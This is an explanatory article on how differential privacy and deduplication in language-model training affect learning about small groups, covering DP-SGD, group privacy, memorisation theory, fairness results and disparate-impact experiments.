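# Do privacy-preserving training methods erase minority perspectives from what models learn?

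## What do private training and deduplication change?

Differential privacy (DP) and deduplication are two methods for limiting how much a machine-learning model copies from its training data. Developers apply both to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in very large collections of text. DP changes the training procedure so that no single piece of data can change the finished model much. Deduplication deletes repeated text from the data before training begins. Either method can also change how much a model learns from rare material, such as a minority dialect or a fact that only a few pages record.

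Both methods respond to language models memorising some of their training text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found that when models trained on standard web datasets generated text without a prompt, over 1% of the tokens belonged to passages copied word for word from the training data. Such passages can contain personal details. Earlier researchers had extracted valid phone numbers and chat usernames from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Rare text carries an extra risk because an unusual combination of village, job and illness may fit only one person.

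Minority groups often face higher privacy risks, according to *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern among closely related languages, where models tend to memorise more from those with less text. These groups may therefore benefit most from limits on memorisation, but they may also lose the most if those limits stop a model from learning about them at all. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, attribute this problem to methods that treat all unusual data alike. A mechanism that stops a model from memorising errors can also discard unusual but valid examples.

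Some researchers dispute how serious the leakage is. *Position* (2025), an essay on privacy in language models, calls it an overrated threat where a passage appeared fewer than four times in the pretraining data. Predictable text is also easy to mistake for memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable unseen passages. The model reproduced ten-token endings of the unseen passages about 24% as often as endings of the seen ones, so good guessing accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. The important question is how far the model depends on the particular example. Li and colleagues give the standard measure, which is the probability that the model gets an example right when that example was in the training data, minus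 the probability when it was left out. DP limits how large differences of this kind can be.

### The guarantee

DP began as a way to publish statistics from databases such as hospital records. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, set out the version that most machine-learning work uses. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

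Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with Maria's record and once without it. For any result Maria might worry about, such as the model completing her home address, the formula caps the probability with her record at e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. The cap also applies in the other direction, since either dataset can take the place of D.

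The privacy budget consists of ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the multiplier is about 1.1. At ε = 2 it is about 7.4, so a result with a one-in-a-million chance without Maria's record could have at most about a seven-in-a-million chance with it, leaving δ aside. At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. Ponomareva and colleagues still describe ε up to 10 as usual in deep learning, compared with values below one for simple statistics, and they see some benefit even in a weak guarantee. Researchers try to keep δ below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise the definition would permit a procedure that published one record at random.

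A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but generally a less accurate model for the same amount of data and computation, though more of either can recover some of the lost accuracy. At ε = 0, the result could not depend on the data at all, so the model would learn nothing. A model trained with DP can still learn general patterns. If thousands of people describe the same festival, the model can learn about it because no one person's account makes much difference. If only three people describe it, each account matters much more, so the model is less likely to learn about it.

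### One step of private training

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training lowers the network's loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are, by computing a gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moving the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The standard private version of this procedure is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the form now in general use, and a decade later *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still lays out essentially the same step:

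1. Sample a batch. The procedure picks each of the N training examples independently with a small probability q, which gives about L = qN examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, and one of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction.
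4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by L and update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · (noisy sum)/L, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Clipping each example's gradient to a length of at most C ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough to obscure that change. Clipping only the average would not work, because one extreme example could still dominate it. The noise stays the same size however many examples are in the sum, so it has less effect in a large batch. A small group benefits less from this because it contributes few examples to each batch, and its examples often have longer gradients, so clipping removes more of them.

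Every training step reveals a little about the data, and a calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. A tighter calculation can prove a much smaller privacy loss (ε) for the same training and noise. For a run of 10,000 steps that sampled 1% of the data each time, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues could prove ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34.

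### What counts as one record

The definition involves adding or removing a record, so someone has to decide what counts as a record, which is called the privacy unit. It may be a single training example or everything one user contributed. The second choice protects people better when each of them supplies many examples. With the user as the unit, a small language whose web pages come mostly from a dozen writers amounts to about a dozen units, however much they have written.

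Google's VaultGemma shows how much this choice matters. The company trained this one-billion-parameter language model with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The same document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. Somebody whose details appear in fifty sequences therefore has much weaker protection than ε = 2 suggests. The team prompted the model with 50-token openings from roughly a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations. That is encouraging, though Cooper and colleagues warn that failing to extract text does not prove that a model has not memorised it. For ordinary prose there may be no fully satisfactory unit, since one person's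 secret can appear in other people's messages.

The stage of training at which developers apply DP also matters. Pretraining teaches a model general language from a huge collection of text, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for particular uses. Preference training adjusts the model further using people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers can use DP at any of these stages, but the VaultGemma team points out that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so whatever the model memorised in pretraining stays exposed.

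### Removing duplicates

Deduplication comes in three kinds, which differ in how alike two texts must be before one of them goes.

Exact deduplication removes identical text. A program can compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of each item and drop any item whose hash matches an earlier one. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, also does this for preference data, computing each hash from both the chosen and the rejected answer. Lee and colleagues also removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more from otherwise different documents. In C4, a widely used web dataset, they found one 61-word sentence, apparently advertising wedding design, more than 60,000 times.

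Near deduplication catches texts that differ in only a few words, such as two airline advertisements with different cities and dates. The usual tool is MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap in short runs of words or characters. Lee and colleagues used runs of five tokens and measured the share of a pair's distinct runs that appear in both documents. With their settings, a pair that shares 80% of its runs has a 99.5% chance of becoming a candidate match, compared with about 30% for a pair that shares 70% and almost none for a pair that shares 50%. A second, slower comparison then confirms or rejects each candidate.

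Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. A separate model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program groups nearby embeddings into clusters and, within each cluster, drops documents that are too close to another. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, used this method after MinHash, and the two together removed about 80% of the documents. People decide how close is too close. *SieveIVF* (2026), which describes a system for faster deduplication at the Chinese company Tencent, lets users choose both the embedding model and the threshold. With a loose threshold, the program could treat two accounts of the same event in different dialects as duplicates.

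Removing copies reduces memorisation because repetition has an outsized effect on it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models reproduced a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. They also found that a model trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text. But deduplication does not limit the influence of the copy that remains. A password that appears once stays in the training data, and Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough for data as sensitive as passwords or medical records.

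Exact deduplication can also miss copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in a model's fine-tuning data, ten times each, and tested how well an attacker could tell planted sequences from new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.90 with identical copies, 0.87 when four tokens differed in each copy, and 0.59 for a sequence planted only once. Repetition can also weaken DP's protection, because the stated bound covers one unit and ten copies may count as ten. Kandpal and colleagues therefore recommend deduplication even for models trained with DP.

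Developers often use two other privacy measures alongside these. Federated learning trains a shared model on people's own devices and collects only the resulting updates. It is not DP on its own because, as *DataGuard* (2026) points out, attackers can still extract information about the data from the trained model. Developers also filter out personal details such as names and phone numbers before training, but this protects only the details the filter recognises.

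### How to tell whether a perspective is missing

A minority perspective, for present purposes, means the facts, language varieties and values of a group that supplies a small share of the training data. No single test covers all of that, and researchers have measured at least four different things:

- **Accuracy for a group:** how often a model gets a task right for the group's members, for instance when it labels their posts as positive or negative.
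- **Competence in a dialect or language:** how well a model predicts, understands and writes it.
- **Recall of rare facts:** whether a model can answer questions about people, places or events that few documents mention.
- **Representation of opinions or values:** how closely a model's answers match the range of views that the group's members hold.

Evidence on one of these does not settle another. A model could write fluently in a dialect and still answer moral questions the way the majority would. It could also lose the name of a village's founder without getting worse at the village's language. Even two measures of the same task can give different results. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained private models to predict people's incomes. They found that DP widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the models ranked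 high earners above low earners.

Comparing groups also needs a baseline, because many models serve minorities worse before anyone adds privacy. Disparate impact here means a difference in what the privacy method costs each group. For a group g, let

cost(g) = loss of the private model on g − loss of the non-private model on g

The disparate impact between groups a and b is then cost(a) − cost(b). The same subtraction works with accuracy, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used when they first showed the effect for DP-SGD in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Suppose privacy lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 93% for a majority and from 85% to 75% for a minority. The gap in the private model is 18 points, but 10 of those were there already, so the disparate impact is 8 points. Disparate impact can also be small because the model has become worse for everyone.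 Demelius and colleagues cite earlier work in which very strict privacy budgets made groups more equal because the model's output became closer to random for all of them.

Erasure is a stronger claim. It means that a model trained with a privacy method fails to learn something it would have learned from the same source data without that method. Showing this requires comparing two models that differ only in whether the method was used. For deduplication, the source data is the collection before repeats are removed. If neither model learns a language because the collection contains too little of it, the privacy method has erased nothing. The example above does not show erasure either, because the private model still gets 75% of the minority's cases right, which means it learned the task, though less well.

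## Must a private model ignore small groups?

DP could erase minority perspectives for two reasons. The guarantee might prevent any algorithm from learning about a small group, or it might allow such learning but DP-SGD and other current algorithms fail at it. Better algorithms could help only in the second case. The guarantee puts a hard limit on what a model can learn from one or two records, but the limit loosens quickly as a group supplies more.

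### What the guarantee allows

The definition of DP covers one unit of data, but it also implies a weaker guarantee for groups. Suppose dataset D contains k units that D′ lacks. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of k neighbouring pairs, and applying the definition to each pair in turn multiplies the bound by e^ε every time. The result is called group privacy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ

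For a group of k units, the privacy loss grows from ε to kε, but the most that the group's data can multiply a result's probability grows exponentially with k. At ε = 2, leaving δ aside, this maximum multiplier is about 7.4 for one unit, 403 for three and 4.9 × 10⁸ for ten. A result with a one-in-a-million chance without the data could therefore have at most a 403-in-a-million chance with three people's records. With ten people's records, the calculated cap is above 1, so it places no limit on the probability. The allowance δ also grows, and for ten units at ε = 2 the formula multiplies it by about 660 million, which turns 10⁻¹⁰ into 0.07.

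The value of k depends on the privacy unit. In the earlier example of a small language with a dozen writers, suppose each has published 100 pages and ε is a strict 0.1. If the unit is a page, k is 1,200 and the multiplier is e^120, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. If the unit is a writer, k is 12 and the multiplier is about 3.3, so the model could behave only a little differently from one that had never seen the language.

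Group privacy also limits accuracy. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that applies under pure DP, where δ = 0. Suppose one dataset contains k pages about a village festival and another lacks them. An ideal model would name the festival if trained on the first dataset but not if trained on the second. Under pure DP, the probabilities of the two mistakes must add up to at least e^(−kε). At ε = 2, this minimum is 13.5% for one page, 0.25% for three and about two in a billion for ten.

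The same paper has a more encouraging result about a simplified task, in which a learner picks the best-fitting language from a list of candidates (each "language" is a set of strings). Privacy makes this task almost no harder, because the choice depends on error rates across the whole sample, and many records would have to change to reverse it. But producing a new valid string can depend on whether one particular string is in the sample, and pure DP can slow learning in that case.

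A loose bound allows learning but does not guarantee it. A procedure that ignores its data and always outputs the same model satisfies DP at every ε. Other procedures use the data but learn less than the guarantee allows. Suppose 100 people from a small community all answer yes to a question, and a program must report the majority answer with ε = 0.1 for each person's answer. If it flips each answer with probability 47.5% before counting, it will report the right majority about 69% of the time. If it instead counts the true answers and adds suitable random noise once, to the total, it will be right about 99.7% of the time with the same privacy protection. With only one respondent, though, no method with ε = 0.1 could be right more than 52.5% of the time, averaged over the two possible answers.

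### Why a learner needs its rarest examples

How much these limits matter depends on how much rare examples contribute to accuracy. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that together they contribute a great deal. He models data as a mixture of many subpopulations whose frequencies the learner does not know in advance. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide into species, and each species into close-ups, birds in flight and so on. When the frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once in the training data, and Feldman calls these lone examples singletons.

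When a subpopulation has only one example in the training data, fitting that example can be useful. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the number of training examples, learning its label from that example will help with about one in every n future cases. Other single examples are outliers from subpopulations so rare that they will probably never appear again. One example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the model can benefit from the useful examples only by fitting the useless ones as well.

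Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In the simplest case, for any learning algorithm A,

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A gets wrong]

Here err(A) is the algorithm's expected error on new data, and opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve from the same training data. The price per singleton, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared exactly once:

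τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The term α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of seeing that subpopulation once in n draws, and the extra α in the numerator turns the ratio into an average frequency.

In one of Feldman's constructions, scaled to 1,000 training examples, half of all data comes from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half comes from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. The training data will contain about 184 singletons of the first kind and 500 of the second, so τ₁ is about 0.00027. If there are two equally likely labels and the learner guesses on all 684 singletons, it gets half of them wrong and loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. Almost all of that loss comes from the 184 singletons of the first kind. A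 learner that somehow knew which ones they were could ignore the other 500 and lose only about 0.03 points.

For a more realistic long tail, Feldman uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples (n), about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

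The argument assumes that the learner cannot work out a singleton's label from the rest of the data. For minority perspectives, whether this holds depends on what the model has to learn. A model can infer much of a dialect from other text because the dialect shares most of its grammar with the standard language, but the rest of the data might not reveal who founded a particular village.

Feldman also derives a limit on how accurately a DP model can label singletons. If the best guess without the example is right with probability p, a private model gets the label right with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. With ten equally likely labels, this cap is about 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2, and it disappears above ε ≈ 2.3. The cap is much lower for facts with many possible answers. Suppose that 1,000 names are equally plausible for the village's founder, that each page is one privacy unit, and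 that ε = 2. If one page gives the name, the model can recall it at most about 0.7% of the time. Under group privacy, the cap rises to about 40% with three pages and disappears with four. These page counts are minimums for any algorithm with this privacy guarantee, and real models may need many more repetitions.

The theory also predicts that some groups lose more accuracy than others. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. When he limits memorisation to a degree that matches ε ≈ 1.8 in his setting, the larger group loses about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and the smaller one about 3.5. Variety within a group also matters. A group with 50,000 examples spread over 25,000 subpopulations loses about 3.1 points, so an internally varied community could lose more than a uniform one of the same size.

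### Evidence from real and simplified data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. Retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken too much computation, so they developed a way to estimate how much each training example affected each prediction. The memorised examples included outliers and mislabelled images, but also unusual images with correct labels. Removing the memorised examples lowered accuracy significantly.

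They then looked for pairs of images where removing one memorised training image would make the network fail on a particular test image but leave its other predictions almost unchanged. They found many, and the two images usually looked alike. This is good evidence that memorising a rare example can help a model with new cases of the same kind. However, the experiments did not use DP, and image classification is quite different from learning a language or a community's values.

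Li and colleagues also criticize Feldman's theory for treating all unusual data alike. Feldman would presumably reply that a learner with a single example can't tell what kind of unusual data it has. It could do so with more information, such as a record of where the text came from or a second example from the same source.

A model may need to memorise more than the label. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) studies simplified tasks where an accurate model has to store nearly everything about many singletons, including details irrelevant to the task. In one task, each class fixes the values of some features and leaves the rest random. One example of a class doesn't show which features are fixed, so the learner must store them all. Similarly, a model trained on only one letter in a rare dialect might have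 to store all its unusual spellings, because one letter doesn't show which belong to the dialect and which are the writer's own mistakes.

Brown and colleagues prove that any algorithm trained on n examples of d bits each must store an amount of information about them proportional to n × d to come close to the best possible accuracy. Much of that information would be irrelevant even to somebody who knew the true distribution. This conflicts directly with privacy because the model must store unique examples from small subpopulations, including their peculiarities, and these are likely to be the most sensitive parts of the data. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which is less true of natural language. The model must also store so much partly because examples are scarce. With enough examples of each class, the learner can see which features matter, and a far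 smaller model is then sufficient for some of the tasks.

### Equal accuracy under pure DP

Another group of theorems concerns fairness, meaning equal treatment of groups by some statistical measure. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, showed that in some cases DP rules out exactly equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups, even for a learner that knows the full distribution of the data. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) gives the stronger form that later researchers often cite, in which no classifier that satisfies both pure DP and equal opportunity can be more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer. In lending, for example, equal opportunity means that among people who would repay a loan, the same share of each group gets one.

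Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in the original proof, where a classifier that was supposed to be unfair on a second dataset was in fact fair on it. He then proved a stronger version by a different route:

1. Under pure DP, if an algorithm has any chance of producing a certain classifier from one dataset, it has some chance of producing it from every neighbouring dataset. Otherwise the formula would require a positive number to be no larger than zero.
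2. A chain of neighbours connects any two datasets, so the algorithm could produce that classifier from any data whatsoever.
3. If the algorithm must always output a fair classifier, each classifier it can produce has to be fair on every possible distribution.
4. For any classifier that treats two people differently, one can construct a distribution on which it is unfair. Only classifiers that give everybody the same answer remain.

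The proof works for every finite ε, including values too large to protect anyone, so we can learn little from it about the drawbacks of strong privacy. It depends instead on banning unfair outputs absolutely, for every possible dataset. Relaxing the assumptions can remove the impossibility. Cummings and colleagues themselves give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine DP with equalized odds, a stricter condition than equal opportunity, and avoids the impossibility by allowing δ above zero. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) describes distributions where exact equal opportunity makes a classifier useless even without a privacy requirement.

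Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that when data contains many rare subpopulations, an algorithm with strict privacy and high average accuracy must do worse on the rare ones. Giving up some average accuracy can restore fairness, but it may do so only by making results worse for the majority, which doesn't help a minority that wants the model to represent it accurately.

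### Equal performance across languages

Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about languages. They call a model linguistically fair if its loss is the same in every language, and argue that this is compatible with DP. They note that a model that guesses at random is both fair and private. Their main theorem extends this to useful models under two strong assumptions: the training data is parallel, so every sentence appears in all the languages, and the model gives translations of a sentence identical internal representations.

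Fairness follows because identical representations lead to identical performance. The privacy proof relies on k-anonymity, an older standard that requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. With 15 languages, each sentence has the same representation as its 14 translations, so k = 15. Rust and Søgaard argue that k-anonymity implies DP here because training starts from random parameters and samples its data at random. They conclude that the model satisfies DP with ε = 0.

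That conclusion is too strong to be right. If removing any one sentence never changes the distribution of trained models, then removing all of them one after another does not change it either, so the model has learned nothing from its data. Reading the theorem as covering only the removal of one sentence from a complete parallel collection does not solve the problem, because DP has to hold for every neighbouring pair, including incomplete collections. The step from k-anonymity also fails when all the copies contain the same secret. A model could well reproduce a phone number that appears in 15 translations. Rust and Søgaard acknowledge that an attacker might still obtain such a number, but say the attacker would be unable to tell which language it leaked from.

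The assumptions would also exclude much of what a minority perspective contains. Small languages usually have little parallel text, and what a community writes about itself often has no counterpart in other languages. Rust and Søgaard agree that their conditions rarely hold in practice and present the theorem partly as a reminder that sharing representations across languages can help privacy. The theorem therefore leaves open whether private models can serve all languages equally.

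The paper also identifies a drawback of DP for transparency. Some methods explain a prediction by finding the training examples that influenced it most, and they work best when a few examples had much more influence than the rest. DP limits the influence of any single example, which would make it harder to check whether a community's own texts had shaped an answer about that community.

Rust and Søgaard used DP to fine-tune XLM-R Base, a model pretrained on 100 languages, on two tasks. The first was part-of-speech tagging, which is labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. The second was inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task they trained on seven languages and tested on seven different ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

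| ε | Tagging, average | Inference, average | Inference, German | Inference, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 36.1 | 37.0 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 80.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 53.2 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 |
| 30 | 80.8 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.3 |
| No DP | 82.7 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 62.5 |

Private training reduced accuracy far more on inference than on tagging. At ε = 1, the inference models did little better than the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Swahili had by far the least pretraining text of the inference test languages, but it did not lose the most accuracy. At ε = 8, it lost 9.3 points and German lost 12.0, and each lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The gap between them shrank from 8.0 points without DP to 2.5 at ε = 1, mainly because German started further above chance.

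Rust and Søgaard also measured how closely the models aligned translations, for instance by checking whether a sentence's nearest match in another language was its translation. Alignment was highest without DP, second highest at ε = 1, where accuracy was worst, and lower at intermediate privacy budgets. No setting combined strong privacy, good accuracy and close alignment. At every privacy level, alignment was best between similar languages and languages with plenty of pretraining text.

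The private data in these experiments contained no small group. It had the same number of sentences from each fine-tuning language and none from the test languages. XLM-R had already learned all of these languages in pretraining, without DP.

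## Why does private training cost small groups more accuracy?

The privacy guarantee cannot explain all of the accuracy that small groups lose. At ε = 6, group privacy places no useful limit on what a model can learn from 500 examples, but models trained with DP-SGD still learn much less from them than ordinary models do. The loss comes from clipping and noise, the two steps that make DP-SGD private. Researchers disagree about which effect of these steps matters most and how much a group's size contributes.

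### An experiment with one rare digit

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied the problem with MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of every other digit. An ordinary model already misses 8s more often than other digits because they resemble 3s and 9s, so the 8s were difficult as well as rare. For comparison, they used the 2s, which have little to do with the model's mistakes on 8s.

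Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s, so accuracy fell 19 percentage points more on the 8s than on the 2s. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, to 93%, and so did noise alone, but the two together lowered it by 20. Developers can't drop either step, because DP requires both.

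The lengths of the gradients before clipping help explain this. A long gradient means the network still has a lot to correct. In ordinary training, the gradients for the 8s had an average length of 12 at first, and those for the common digits averaged less than 3. After ten epochs (passes through the data), the averages for all of these digits were below 1. With clipping and noise together, the average for the common digits fell from 23 to 11, while the average for the 8s reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs. Clipping a gradient from length 110 to length 1 removes more than 99% of it.

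Clipping alone did limited harm because the shortened gradients could still push the network in a consistent direction, and many small corrections add up. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that noise alone did limited harm because the unclipped gradients of the 8s, with lengths above 20, were large enough to outweigh it. When both steps are used, clipping shortens those gradients to roughly the size of the noise, and the noise then hides much of what remains. Training for longer used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap.

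### The arithmetic of one batch

The network learned from batches of 256 images, which contained on average 256 × 500/54,649 ≈ 2.3 eights and 256 × 5,958/54,649 ≈ 28 twos. After clipping, each image contributes a gradient with a length of at most 1. Even if all the gradients for a digit point in the same direction, their sum has a length of at most 2.3 for the eights and 28 for the twos in an average batch. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction, so the signal is at most 2.9 times the noise for the eights and 35 times the noise for the twos.

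For a group with n_g examples among N, a batch of size B and a noise multiplier σ, this best-case ratio is

signal/noise = (B · n_g/N) / σ

The clipping bound C does not appear because raising it increases the signal and the noise by the same factor when every gradient in the group is longer than C. The table shows how the ratio changes with each setting. Its last two rows assume gradient lengths of 110 for the eights and 11 for the twos, which were the lengths at the end of the private run.

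| Setting | Eights per batch | Ratio for eights | Ratio for twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (B = 256, σ = 0.8, C = 1) | 2.3 | 2.9 | 35 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 140 |
| Twice the noise (σ = 1.6) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 17 |
| Only 50 eights | 0.24 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Clipping bound of 10 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 35 |
| Clipping bound of 50 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 7.7 |

A larger batch helps both digits, but it also weakens privacy unless the developer adds more noise, because each image has a greater chance of being included in any given step. In the MNIST experiments, larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap but raised ε, and overall accuracy still fell. Much rarer groups would need enormous batches. If a dialect supplies one in every 100,000 training sequences, a batch needs about 230,000 sequences to contain 2.3 from that dialect on average.

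When the training set has only 50 images of the digit 8, most batches contain none of them, and their average signal is smaller than the noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the private network could not learn the digit from 50 images at any ε below 10. This would count as erasure if a network trained without privacy could learn it from the same images, but that network's accuracy also depended on the number of examples.

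Raising the clipping bound does not improve the ratio for the eights. It can narrow the gap only by making the twos worse off, since their gradients stop growing at 11 while the noise keeps increasing. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) describes the same dilemma, in which a low bound cuts off too much of the gradients and a high one adds too much noise. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) reports a test on artificial data in which raising the bound from 1 to 10 made little difference to how well a simple model learned rare classes. Reducing the noise did help when the training method adjusted the step size separately for each parameter.

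The ratio describes a single step, and training takes thousands. Across all 431,000 parameters, the noise in one step has a total length of about 525, which is longer than the sum of all 256 clipped gradients can be. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and mostly cancels out, while useful gradients add up if they point in a consistent direction. This averaging helps the eights less because about one batch in ten contains none, and in the others their gradients compete with those of about 254 images of other digits. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its results, in which the signals of large groups stayed above the noise and accuracy collapsed for underrepresented groups.

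The arithmetic explains which group loses more accuracy but does not predict how much more. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the experiment at ε = 6.55, and accuracy on the 8s fell from 93% to 25%. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, ran a version at ε = 5.90, and it fell from 84% to 26%. Accuracy on the 2s fell by 7 and 9 points, so the disparate impact was 61 and 49 points, compared with 19 in the original. All three experiments had about 500 eights and similar privacy budgets, which suggests that details of the network and its training can greatly change the disparate impact. Demelius and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which DP-SGD did not necessarily have a disparate impact once the researchers chose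 training settings specifically for private training.

### Gradient length and curvature

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived a formula for the damage that one step of DP-SGD does to a group. They approximated the group's loss after the step using its slope and curvature before the step, and then separated the terms that ordinary training would not have. For a group a, these are roughly

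extra loss from clipping ≈ η · ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩ + a curvature correction

extra loss from noise ≈ ½ · η² · s² · Tr(H_a)

In the first line, η is the learning rate, g_a is the group's average gradient, and g and ḡ are the average gradients of the whole dataset before and after clipping. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. So clipping hurts a group when the part of the gradient it removes, g − ḡ, would have lowered that group's loss. The curvature correction is usually small.

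In the second line, s is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, and Tr(H_a) adds up the curvature of the group's loss over all the parameters. Noise moves the model by the same amount for every group, but that random move can raise a group's loss a lot if the loss curves steeply upwards around the current parameters, and makes little difference if the loss is nearly flat there.

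Input size and closeness to the boundary between answers both influence these terms. In a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to the size of its input numbers, so groups with large or extreme values tend to have longer gradients. Curvature also grows with input size, and it is greatest when the model assigns the answers equal probabilities. For two possible answers, it is proportional to 1 − p₁² − p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are those probabilities. This is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and about 0.02 when one of them is 99%, so noise does roughly 25 times as much damage in the first case. A group whose members often fall near the boundary between two answers can therefore lose more accuracy even if it is large.

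A group's share of the data affects its extra loss through the model's earlier training, although Tran and colleagues conclude from their experiments that this share may not be a main factor. The formula for noise contains no group size, but it applies to the current model, which depends on the data used to train it so far. A network trained on few 8s will be less certain about them and have longer gradients for them, which increases both kinds of extra loss later on.

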